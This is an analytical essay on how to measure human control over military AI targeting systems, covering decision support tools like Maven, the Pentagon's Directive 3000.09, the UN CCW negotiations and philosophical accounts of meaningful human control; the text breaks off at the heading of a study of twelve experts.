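# Measuring human control over military AI: why the concepts are hard to turn into measurements

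## What it would take to measure human control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, pick out possible targets and recommend attacks. Governments say that people must stay in charge of the decision to use force, but there is no agreed way to check whether they do. Two standards dominate the debate. Meaningful human control, common in United Nations and campaign texts, requires that people have real, not just formal, control over the use of force. Appropriate human judgement, the standard in US policy, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Some researchers instead study how much military users trust AI.

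### What a decision support system does

A decision support system is software that offers recommendations, such as possible targets, which a person can accept or reject. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes three functions. A system can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend an action, for instance by nominating a target. Some systems perform all three functions and others only one. Their inputs include satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals.

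Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them, work only in the mission phase. Decision support systems can be used in all four, although their use for setting goals is still more an aspiration than a practice. If an autonomous weapon misclassifies a civilian as a combatant, an attack can follow directly. The same error in a support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so the risk depends largely on whether users can and do challenge the system's output. The US Patriot missile system can fall on either side of this boundary, depending on whether it is in manual mode, where the operator decides to engage, or "auto-fire" mode, where engagement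 is automatic.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the US military, is the most prominent current example. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). That is an average of about one target every three minutes, but because many people work in parallel, the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target.

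Figures of this kind raise the worry that human approval becomes a formality. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the law of war requires humans to determine whether an attack is lawful. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a person might launch an attack based solely on a system's output and so serve as a "human rubber stamp", when the law requires them to assess all the information reasonably available. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for limits on speed and scale that keep decisions within users' cognitive capacities. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* reports an assurance from Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign in Iran, that humans will always make the final decision on what to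 shoot. That assurance is compatible with the worry, because a person can make every final decision without contributing anything to it.

### From a concept to a measurement

Operationalisation means turning a concept into something observable. Social scientists have done this for decades with contested ideas such as democracy and ideology, and *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts their method to AI. Operationalising a standard such as human control takes four steps.

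Researchers first have to choose one explicit definition of "human control", because the phrase has many meanings. They might say that an officer controls a strike decision if the officer knows enough to judge the target, does judge it, and can stop the strike. They then split the definition into attributes, here knowledge, judgement and the power to stop, and attach an indicator to each. The indicator for knowledge might be the number of sources the officer opened beyond the system's own summary. For judgement, it might be the share of wrong recommendations the officer rejected, and for the power to stop, the share of refusals after which no strike took place.

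Any method of combining the indicators involves a judgement about control. If an officer scores 1 for knowledge, 1 for judgement and 0 for the power to stop a strike, averaging gives 0.67, a fairly high score, while multiplying gives 0. Multiplying fits the definition better, because an officer who cannot stop a strike does not control it.

The fourth step is to set a passing threshold. Wallach and colleagues' framework doesn't need this step because its aim is valid measurement, but a standard does. Someone has to decide whether rejecting nine out of ten wrong recommendations is good enough. No experiment can settle that, because it is a decision about how many mistaken attacks to tolerate.

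Wallach and colleagues insist on separating the definition from the measuring instrument, because people who cannot assess the instrument can still debate the definition. For military AI, those people include lawyers, commanders and civilians in the places the weapons strike.

A measure can fail by being unreliable or by lacking construct validity. A reliable measure gives consistent results, so two people who apply it to the same case should get the same score. (This is different from the reliability of a system, which means how often the system is right.) Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept. Counting approvals in a log is reliable, since everyone who counts gets the same number, but that number may have little to do with control.

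Validity is hard to establish because nobody can observe control directly and compare the score with it. Researchers instead check indirectly whether a measure looks reasonable, covers every attribute in the definition, agrees with other measures of the same concept, and differs from measures of other concepts. The share of approved targets that turn out to be correct fails the last test, because it rises whenever the software improves, even if the officer does nothing. Evidence of validity is also specific to a setting. A measure that works for students at a screen needs to be checked again before it is used in a headquarters at war.

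### Trust, reliance and control

The standard account of trust in machines, Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Here, trust means a user's attitude or expectation that a system will perform reliably, and reliance means what the user does with the system's advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow, so an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

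Trust and reliance can diverge. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants did a colour identification task with an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent during the task for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Trust did not differ between the groups, but participants' dependence on the aid followed its accuracy. Questions about trust alone would have missed this change in behaviour. The task was simple and far from military work, so the result does not show how often trust and reliance diverge in a command post.

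Military research has not always distinguished trust from reliance. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines trust as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish its tasks. It lists three ways researchers measure trust: surveys, physiological signals such as brain activity, and behaviour such as willingness to take the system's advice. The behavioural measure records reliance, although it is presented as a measure of trust.

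Control is a relation between a person, a system and an outcome, so it cannot be measured from the person's attitude or behaviour alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a person can intervene only if they can recognise when action is needed and have the causal influence to carry it out. They warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A well-informed officer is in this position if their refusals do not affect the outcome.

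People can rely on automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is over-reliance, for example when a user follows wrong advice. It includes failing to act because no alarm sounded. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Algorithm aversion is the unwarranted rejection of automated advice, for example when a user rejects correct advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

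Calibration is the match between a user's trust in or reliance on a system and how reliable the system is. A user who expects a system to be right 95 times in 100 trusts it too much if it is right only 70 times. To measure calibration, researchers need independent evidence of the system's performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* states this requirement, but its own study could not meet it and instead asked users to judge their own calibration. In war, this evidence is also often missing, because nobody may ever establish who was in a targeted building.

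### Two officers with the same log

Suppose two officers each receive the same 50 recommendations from a targeting system, 48 of them correct, and approve them all. The diligent officer checks every recommendation against imagery the system did not use. In the two wrong cases the imagery is also misleading, so the officer approves them in good faith. The passive officer approves all 50 without reading them.

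The two officers' approval logs are identical. Each officer accepted every recommendation, including two wrong ones, and was right in 96 per cent of cases. Counting every accepted error as automation bias would attribute two instances to each officer, although only one of them relied on the system blindly. Reading the files would not have prevented the passive officer's errors, because the imagery was misleading in exactly those two cases. The officers would have behaved differently if the imagery had exposed an error, but no such case arose.

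Trust scores might not separate them either. If the passive officer believes that the system is right 96 per cent of the time, that belief is perfectly calibrated, and it may be why the officer does not read.

The table adds four kinds of data that could tell the officers apart. The figures below the first two rows are illustrative.

| | Diligent officer | Passive officer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
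| Approvals that were right | 48 | 48 |
| Typical time per case | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Cases in which the officer opened the imagery | 50 | 0 |
| Cases approved in a first answer, before seeing the advice | 50 | 27 |
| Planted errors rejected | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Time is the easiest of these to collect. A very short time can rule out scrutiny, since nobody can read a file in four seconds, but a long one doesn't prove it, because the officer may have been on the telephone. If a headquarters set a minimum of three minutes, a passive officer could comply by waiting.

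A measure based on the information each officer consulted is harder to satisfy by accident, but an officer can open an image without weighing it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier research that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce people's scrutiny of its reasoning, and an officer who already agrees may look only for confirmation. The source of the information also matters, because if the diligent officer's imagery had come from the same feed the software used, all 50 careful checks could have repeated the software's mistakes.

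The third kind of data is what each officer would have decided without the system. Kahn and colleagues collect it in their experiment by asking for a first answer, showing the advice, and then allowing a change. This addresses a problem raised by Raees and Papangelis, that agreement rates do not show how the advice influenced the user. In the table, the passive officer abandons 23 first answers to match the system, and the diligent officer abandons none. But the procedure changes the work it measures, because having to answer first gives a passive officer a reason to open the file. It also assumes that the officer would have faced the same case without the system. Where software draws up the target list, there may be no unaided decision to compare, because nobody would otherwise have been considering that target.

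Planted errors come closest to testing control, since they create the cases that the log lacked. They also provide errors faster than normal use, in which a system that is wrong 4 per cent of the time takes about 250 cases to produce ten. Ten is still a small sample, and nine rejections out of ten are statistically compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. The errors must also be ones that a careful person could detect, so a good score doesn't measure how well officers handle errors like the two that misled the diligent officer. Officers who expect a test may be more alert than usual. In live operations a planted target requires a guaranteed way of stopping the strike, so exercises are the more natural place for such tests.

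None of these data show what happens after a refusal. If the diligent officer rejects a target and a superior orders the attack anyway, or the case passes to a colleague who approves it without reading it, the officer has exercised judgement without having control. An investigator would have to trace what happened to each rejected target to detect this.

They also don't cover what happened before the file arrived. An essay for E-International Relations (2022) argues that military decisions are the outputs of processes, and that people may cede control when AI changes the process, well before anyone approves a strike. Blanchard and Bruun point out, for example, that a system that ranks targets influences which ones its users see at all. Both officers judged 50 cases that the software had selected using criteria that other people had set. To find out how far those criteria had already determined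 the outcome, an investigator would need the records of the system's design and configuration, and a list of the sites the software left out.

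## The Pentagon directive and the UN talks: standards without a pass mark

An investigator with every record of the two officers' work would still need a standard to judge them by, and official texts are the obvious place to look. A usable standard would have to specify who must have control, over what, when, and how much is enough. Governments and campaigners have been writing such texts since 2012 and have made some progress on the first three questions, but they mostly answer the fourth with adjectives such as "meaningful", "appropriate" and "context-appropriate".

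### Where the two standards came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons. In a 2013 paper on UK policy, Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The phrase spread after states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

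Article 36 explained the phrase mainly by describing two cases it considered unacceptable. In one, a machine applies force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without any real awareness of the situation. Neither case shows how much control is enough. It is also unclear what counts as one attack. If a weapon strikes six vehicles in an afternoon, an assessor has to decide whether that was one attack or six before checking whether anyone controlled it.

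The US phrase is slightly older. It comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, and revised it in January 2023 but kept its central standard. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

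The standard requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise judgement. A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. The directive therefore specifies "who" fairly well and "over what" in general terms, but it has no test for what is appropriate.

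The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered another update of the Pentagon directive within 90 days and a review every year. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, about three weeks after the deadline, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, and never mentions human judgement. Parts of controllability would be easier to measure than human judgement, for instance by timing how long an operator takes to halt a system, but an operator may be able to halt a system without ever considering whether to do so.

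### The US argument that control is not judgement

The United States explained its objection to the word "control" in a working paper for the 2018 UN talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. It argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little judgement, reflexively pressing a button to approve each strike the weapon recommends. It also argued that a person can exercise judgement over the use of force without manual control, because automation can help carry out the person's decisions.

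Suppose a commander decides that a column of tanks is a lawful target and that no fire may land on a nearby village. A gunner who aims unguided shells by hand has full control of the gun, but wind and aiming errors determine where some of the shells fall. A guided munition that homes in on tanks, with software that keeps it out of the village, leaves the gunner less to do. But it may carry out the commander's decision more faithfully, and in this sense engineers can build judgement into a weapon.

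The push-button operator is a good objection to "control" if that means only operating the controls, but a weaker one to *meaningful* human control, because Article 36 did not count such an operator as having it. Both sides would agree that a headquarters staffed by people like the passive officer falls short.

The US and Article 36 standards still differ on timing. Suppose a commander checks that a valley is empty of civilians and activates a weapon that will attack any armoured vehicle there for the next twelve hours. In the ninth hour, refugees arrive and shelter beside one of the vehicles. Under the US standard, the commander may have exercised appropriate judgement at activation, provided that judgement included a sound estimate of how long the valley would stay empty. Under Article 36's standard, if each strike counts as an individual attack, nobody had meaningful control over a strike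 on that vehicle. A researcher would therefore examine what the commander knew at activation to test the US standard, and what somebody knew about each strike to test Article 36's.

In a 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 related the two terms differently from the US government. They treated timely human judgement as one ingredient of meaningful control, alongside others including predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, and accountability. On this account, a commander who thinks carefully but uses an unpredictable weapon exercises judgement without having meaningful control. An indicator of judgement would therefore cover only part of control, whereas under the US standard it would cover most of what matters.

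Built-in judgement is particularly hard to measure as a human contribution. Testers can count how often the guided munition does what the commander wanted. But like a count of correct approvals, that rate would rise with a better sensor even if the commander gave the decision no more thought.

### The British answer: involvement across the lifecycle

The United Kingdom considers the human role over a longer period. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence opposed systems that would operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. This involvement can mean supervising a system in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. The ministry argued that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that fire faster than a person can react.

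This wording covers decisions that an approval log does not record, such as the level of confidence required before the software labels an object a missile, but it also makes measurement harder. On the ship, engineers chose that level, testers accepted an error rate, the captain decided when to switch the system on, and an operator watched the screen. If the system shoots down an airliner, all of them were involved, and an assessor would need a rule for combining their contributions. The policy does not provide one. For example, it does not settle whether careful testing can make up for an operator who was asleep.

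### What the UN text requires

In 2023 the parties to the CCW gave a group of governmental experts three years to formulate elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft known as the rolling text, whose wording on the human role changed repeatedly. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the November 2024 version treated "human control and judgement" as essential. By December 2025, the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

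The chair recognised that this phrase left the main questions open. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked states whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target. He also asked which features of the context should determine how much judgement and control is needed, and when. Answering the second question would have been a first step towards a threshold.

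In the final negotiations the phrase became "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to attach "human" to both words. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because, its delegate said, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations transcript).

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and it specifies ways of exercising them. It also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

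In a session covered by another United Nations transcript, the chair put on record how to read the text's scope. Whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A particular formation that military personnel have identified counts as a "specific group of targets". The term does not include a broad class of objects from which the system itself chooses what to attack, and a weapon used that way remains within the text's scope. Software that only recommends targets appears to fall outside the scope, because a person carries out the attack.

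The table compares the answers that the four texts give.

| Text | Who | Over what | When | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | A person | Individual attacks | For each attack | More than pressing a button without awareness |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Commanders and operators | The use of force | In use, with the means built in at the design stage | "Appropriate levels" |
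| UK policy (2022) | No particular role | Military systems that use AI | Throughout the lifecycle | "Context-appropriate" |
| UN experts' text (2026) | Humans, as Greece reads it | Lethal autonomous weapons | Not necessarily throughout, as Türkiye reads it | Enough to ensure compliance with the law |

The UN text comes closest to answering "how much" because it ties control to a purpose, which is compliance with the law. But compliance is hard to assess. The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and lawyers can disagree about a given strike. Compliance can also result from luck, as it could have in the passive officer's 48 correct approvals.

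The text lost some of its more checkable requirements on the last day. According to IANS, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document and removed provisions that humans must review military targets identified by AI before an attack and that weapons must operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. IANS also reports that Human Rights Watch found the final report no longer referred to explainability or traceability. None of these provisions set a threshold, but they would have helped an assessor. A duty to review targets lets an assessor check whether a review took place, and traceability preserves the records needed to reconstruct it.

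### Where the talks stood at the end of 2026

The experts' text is not binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the CCW's review conference agreed on a two-year process to develop an instrument. The group of experts will also recommend what the instrument's legal nature should be, including whether it should become a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

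Some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and noted that, the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations.

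### Why there is no threshold

One explanation is that states keep the wording open on purpose, and several have come close to saying so. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide its specific forms and methods. Türkiye joined the consensus but put on record its understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. A state that holds either position has little reason to accept a common pass mark that other governments could use to judge its operations.

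This evidence shows what the two governments wanted to avoid, but it does not prove that everyone wanted vague wording. A consensus procedure can produce vague wording even if every participant prefers precision. If one state wants a person to approve each strike and another wants a person only to set the weapon's limits, "control" may be the most specific word that both will sign. Austria, for example, accepted an open text that it had not wanted. It told the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the outcome fell well below its expectations.

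Bargaining between states cannot explain the open wording of Directive 3000.09, because the Pentagon needed no other government's consent to write it. The 2018 US working paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, types of warfare, operational settings and even functions within one weapon. The two explanations are therefore compatible in the US case, since officials deliberately left the term open and justified doing so by appeal to context.

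The appeal to context is reasonable. A crew defending a ship at sea may have seconds to respond to a missile, and there may be few civilian aircraft nearby. An officer planning to bomb a building in a city may have days, and the building may be full of families. A rule requiring someone to study each target for ten minutes would leave the ship defenceless and might still be too lax for the building.

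Yet a standard can vary with context and still have thresholds, if it sets them separately for each use instead of applying one universal number. Doctors adjust a drug's dose to a patient's weight and age, and each patient's dose is still a number. A military could require officers who approve planned strikes on buildings to consult a source independent of the software and to reject nine out of ten planted errors in exercises. For ship defence, it could require the crew to check civilian air routes before activating the system and to be able to stop it within two seconds. These figures are only illustrations.

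Open wording has other advantages. People can satisfy a fixed rule without serving its purpose, as the passive officer could by waiting out a three-minute minimum. Technology also changes faster than treaties, and a threshold written for the weapons of 2012 might have been useless by 2026. The law of war relies on open terms such as "excessive" and "feasible", partly because nobody can list every situation in advance. A demanding threshold might also have left the UN group with no agreed text.

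Open-ended legal terms usually become more specific as courts and other authorities apply them and explain their reasons. After enough decisions, a commander can see what "feasible" has meant in similar cases. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has no comparable public record. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on how the directive's review process applied to any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) said the department was still disclosing little about these reviews.

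Without such a record, the human role can change while the wording stays the same. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026. The new doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A threshold would settle whether monitoring counts as an appropriate level of judgement.

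The US Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This would extend the standard beyond weapon design to planning, and so bring it closer to covering decision support systems. But the bill does not specify what that judgement would look like.

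### What the directive's reviews verify

Directive 3000.09 has a procedure for checking weapons against its standard. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Before development, they verify that the design would let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement and would keep attacks within the intended time and area. They also check that the design limits the consequences of failures and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment.

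The second stage requires more evidence, including a demonstration that the weapon, its interface, the training and the operating procedures together allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. Testing must show that the weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and activate and deactivate its functions. Testers can measure much of this, and they may set numerical pass marks for a particular weapon in documents that the Pentagon does not publish.

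Even a thorough review tests only what a weapon and its trained users can do. Suppose that crews in a trial read the display correctly, reject nine of ten decoys and halt the weapon within two seconds. The reviewers would have good grounds to approve the weapon. Suppose that a year later, a tired operator confirms 30 targets in one night, spending four seconds on each. The weapon still allows judgement, as the review found, but the operator exercised almost none. Detecting that would require data on decisions in the field.

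Many systems never reach the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and some human-supervised defensive systems. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. A weapon whose software finds and ranks targets for an operator can count as semi-autonomous, even if the operator accepts every suggestion. Whether a weapon needs the review therefore depends heavily on how it is classified. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to integrate AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

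A survey on a related set of rules suggests that data from the field may be scarce. The rules are the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, which are guidance and separate from Directive 3000.09. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But if nobody monitors a system in use, there will be no data to show whether its operators exercise the judgement that its design allows.

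## What specialists think control consists of: definitions and a study of twelve experts

Official texts don't specify how much control is required, so researchers who want to measure it must look elsewhere for a definition with observable parts. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have proposed several, but they disagree about what the parts are and about whether a given item is part of control, a precondition for it, or a purpose it serves.

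### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, based their account of control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going outside to help a stranger sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person acts on somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and its software as part of the process that produces a commander's actions, and they turn the two requirements into conditions on the whole system.

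The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It concerns what the system would do if things were different. For example, the system would register children at the target if and only if they were there, and its behaviour would change if the commander's reasons for attacking changed.

A high success rate does not show that a system is tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs contained snow. It did well on similar photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting system could likewise be right 96 per cent of the time by picking out lorries parked near a known depot instead of lorries that carry weapons.

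To test for tracking, researchers therefore have to change one relevant fact, keep the others constant and see whether the outcome changes. The planted errors in the example of the two officers roughly test this for each officer and the software together. The combined system responds to facts that the software misses only when the officer is diligent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone may still have to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond.

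The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. That person need not be present at the attack, because responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. A driver too drunk to control a car, for example, is still responsible for a crash because they decided to drink. The same person must meet both requirements. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's business, and the commander accepts responsibility without knowing those limits, the condition is not met.

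Testers could measure understanding by asking commanders to predict what a system will do in trial cases and comparing the predictions with what it does. A sense of responsibility is harder to measure, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people who are motivated to prevent harm, and a signed form shows only that somebody told the commander who would be blamed.

A system can meet both conditions and still be used unlawfully. On this account, a commander who knowingly chooses an indiscriminate weapon for an illegal attack has meaningful control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and they understand it. The UN experts' text, however, ties control to compliance with the law. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right, a record of lawful strikes is poor evidence of control, and an unlawful strike does not show that control was missing.

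### Reasons that do not settle the choice

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this as a moral question that people must answer case by case. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the question the framework leaves open. A commander may want a quick result while the rules of engagement call for delay. Until someone decides which should prevail, testers cannot say what the system should have done.

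Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the difficulty remains even after someone has chosen the relevant reasons. Sometimes those reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. For most people, a slightly higher salary in law would not settle the choice, as it would if the two careers were equally good.

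Kozlovski's military example is a mutiny over unpaid wages. Commanders have responded to mutinies with anything from negotiation to executions, and must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski considers it absurd to have software assign a number to each consideration and calculate the best response, because no best response exists, however much data and computing power the software has.

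Other philosophers have proposed ways to make tracking workable, and Kozlovski examines three of them.

- Veluwenkamp, in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system should track normative reasons, which really do count in favour of an action, and not whatever happens to motivate the user. Kozlovski replies that normative reasons are often the very ones that fail to settle a choice.
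- Designers could set moral boundaries on what a system considers, but hard choices can arise inside the boundaries.
- Designers could rank reasons by how closely they bear on the immediate action, and let a driver's broader plan to get home safely override the wish to steer by hand. Kozlovski objects that scoring reasons in this way assumes a common unit that may not exist.

The reply to the ranking proposal is less convincing than the other two replies. A rule that safety always comes before convenience ranks the two without needing a common unit. It would still not resolve conflicts between reasons of the same rank.

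The objection also affects tracing when a person relies on a decision support system. Suppose two options are lawful: striking a depot tonight, when a few civilians are nearby, or tomorrow, when there will probably be none but the weapons may be gone. The software recommends tonight. If it explains that the weapons may be gone tomorrow, the officer learns a reason for striking tonight but not why it outweighs the reason to wait. Kozlovski thinks such an explanation may be enough to rule out clearly bad reasons. It is not enough for the officer to justify the choice, or for the choice to express the officer's own values.

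This limits planted errors to testing cases where a fact settles the decision, such as when the supposed depot is a hospital. The choice between striking tonight and waiting until tomorrow has no correct answer, so a rejection rate is meaningless. Researchers could instead randomly vary which of two defensible options the software recommends. If officers choose whichever option it recommends, the software is deciding. This test would show whether the officers or the software made the choice, but not whether the choice was wise. It is unknown how often such cases arise in targeting, and Kozlovski leaves documenting them to later research.

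### Kwik's five elements

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) starts from existing texts instead of a theory. Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, collected what governments, organisations and academics had written about meaningful human control between 2013 and 2021. Kwik considered any claim that a condition contributed to control and gave every claim equal weight. Kwik then sorted the claims into the six categories of an earlier report by Amanda Musco Eklund, and merged and split them until five categories remained: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability.

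The commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a valley illustrates all five. The commander learns what the weapon's sensors can distinguish, who lives in the valley and how the weapon will react to what it finds there (awareness). The commander then decides whether to use this weapon (weaponeering, the military term for matching a weapon to a target) and restricts it to attacking armoured vehicles within a two-hour period (context control). With this knowledge and these limits, the commander can foresee what the weapon is likely to hit (prediction) and can fairly be asked to answer for the result (accountability).

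Weaponeering and context control are the clearest parts of control, because they are the only elements through which the commander acts to determine the outcome. Awareness is a condition for control, since an analyst can know everything about a weapon and have no say in its use. Kwik follows Eklund in calling prediction a "goal-element", which the other elements serve, and treats accountability as the end result of the scheme. In the published reviews, one of the journal's expert reviewers singled this out as an important proposition. Prediction is arguably also a condition, since a commander needs some forecast before deciding whether to use the weapon.

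If prediction follows from awareness and context control, adding all three into a score counts the same thing twice. Including accountability is worse, because an army could raise its score by naming someone in advance to hold accountable for each strike, without giving that person any more influence over the strikes.

The elements can also compensate for one another. Kwik cites the view that commanders who do not understand a weapon's software can make up for it by restricting the weapon more tightly. Multiplying the indicators would give a score of zero to a commander who knows nothing about the software but confines the weapon to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. Averaging them would let tight limits offset that ignorance even in a crowded city, so a sound formula would have to account for where the weapon is used.

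Kwik looked for common ground, and anyone who uses that method tends to find it. The texts disagree mainly on whether control requires a live link through which an operator can intervene after launch. Some call the link essential and others reject it as a legal requirement, so Kwik included it with a caveat. An assessor who scores systems on the live link is therefore taking a side in an unresolved dispute. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that unsupervised systems can extend their users' will and so remain under meaningful human control, while *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues for prohibiting weapons of that kind.

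Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, start from the purposes of control and derive three roles that people must keep. A person must act as a fail-safe, be someone who can be held accountable, and exercise moral agency, which rests on concern for human dignity. They would let the required level of control vary, with a high level as the default and exceptions only for specific weapons and uses on which states agree.

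All three accounts include accountability, but they relate it to control differently. It overlaps with a condition of control for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it is a result of control for Kwik, and it is a role for Amoroso and Tamburrini. Two researchers could therefore both say they measure accountability as an element of control and still be measuring different things.

### The repertory-grid study

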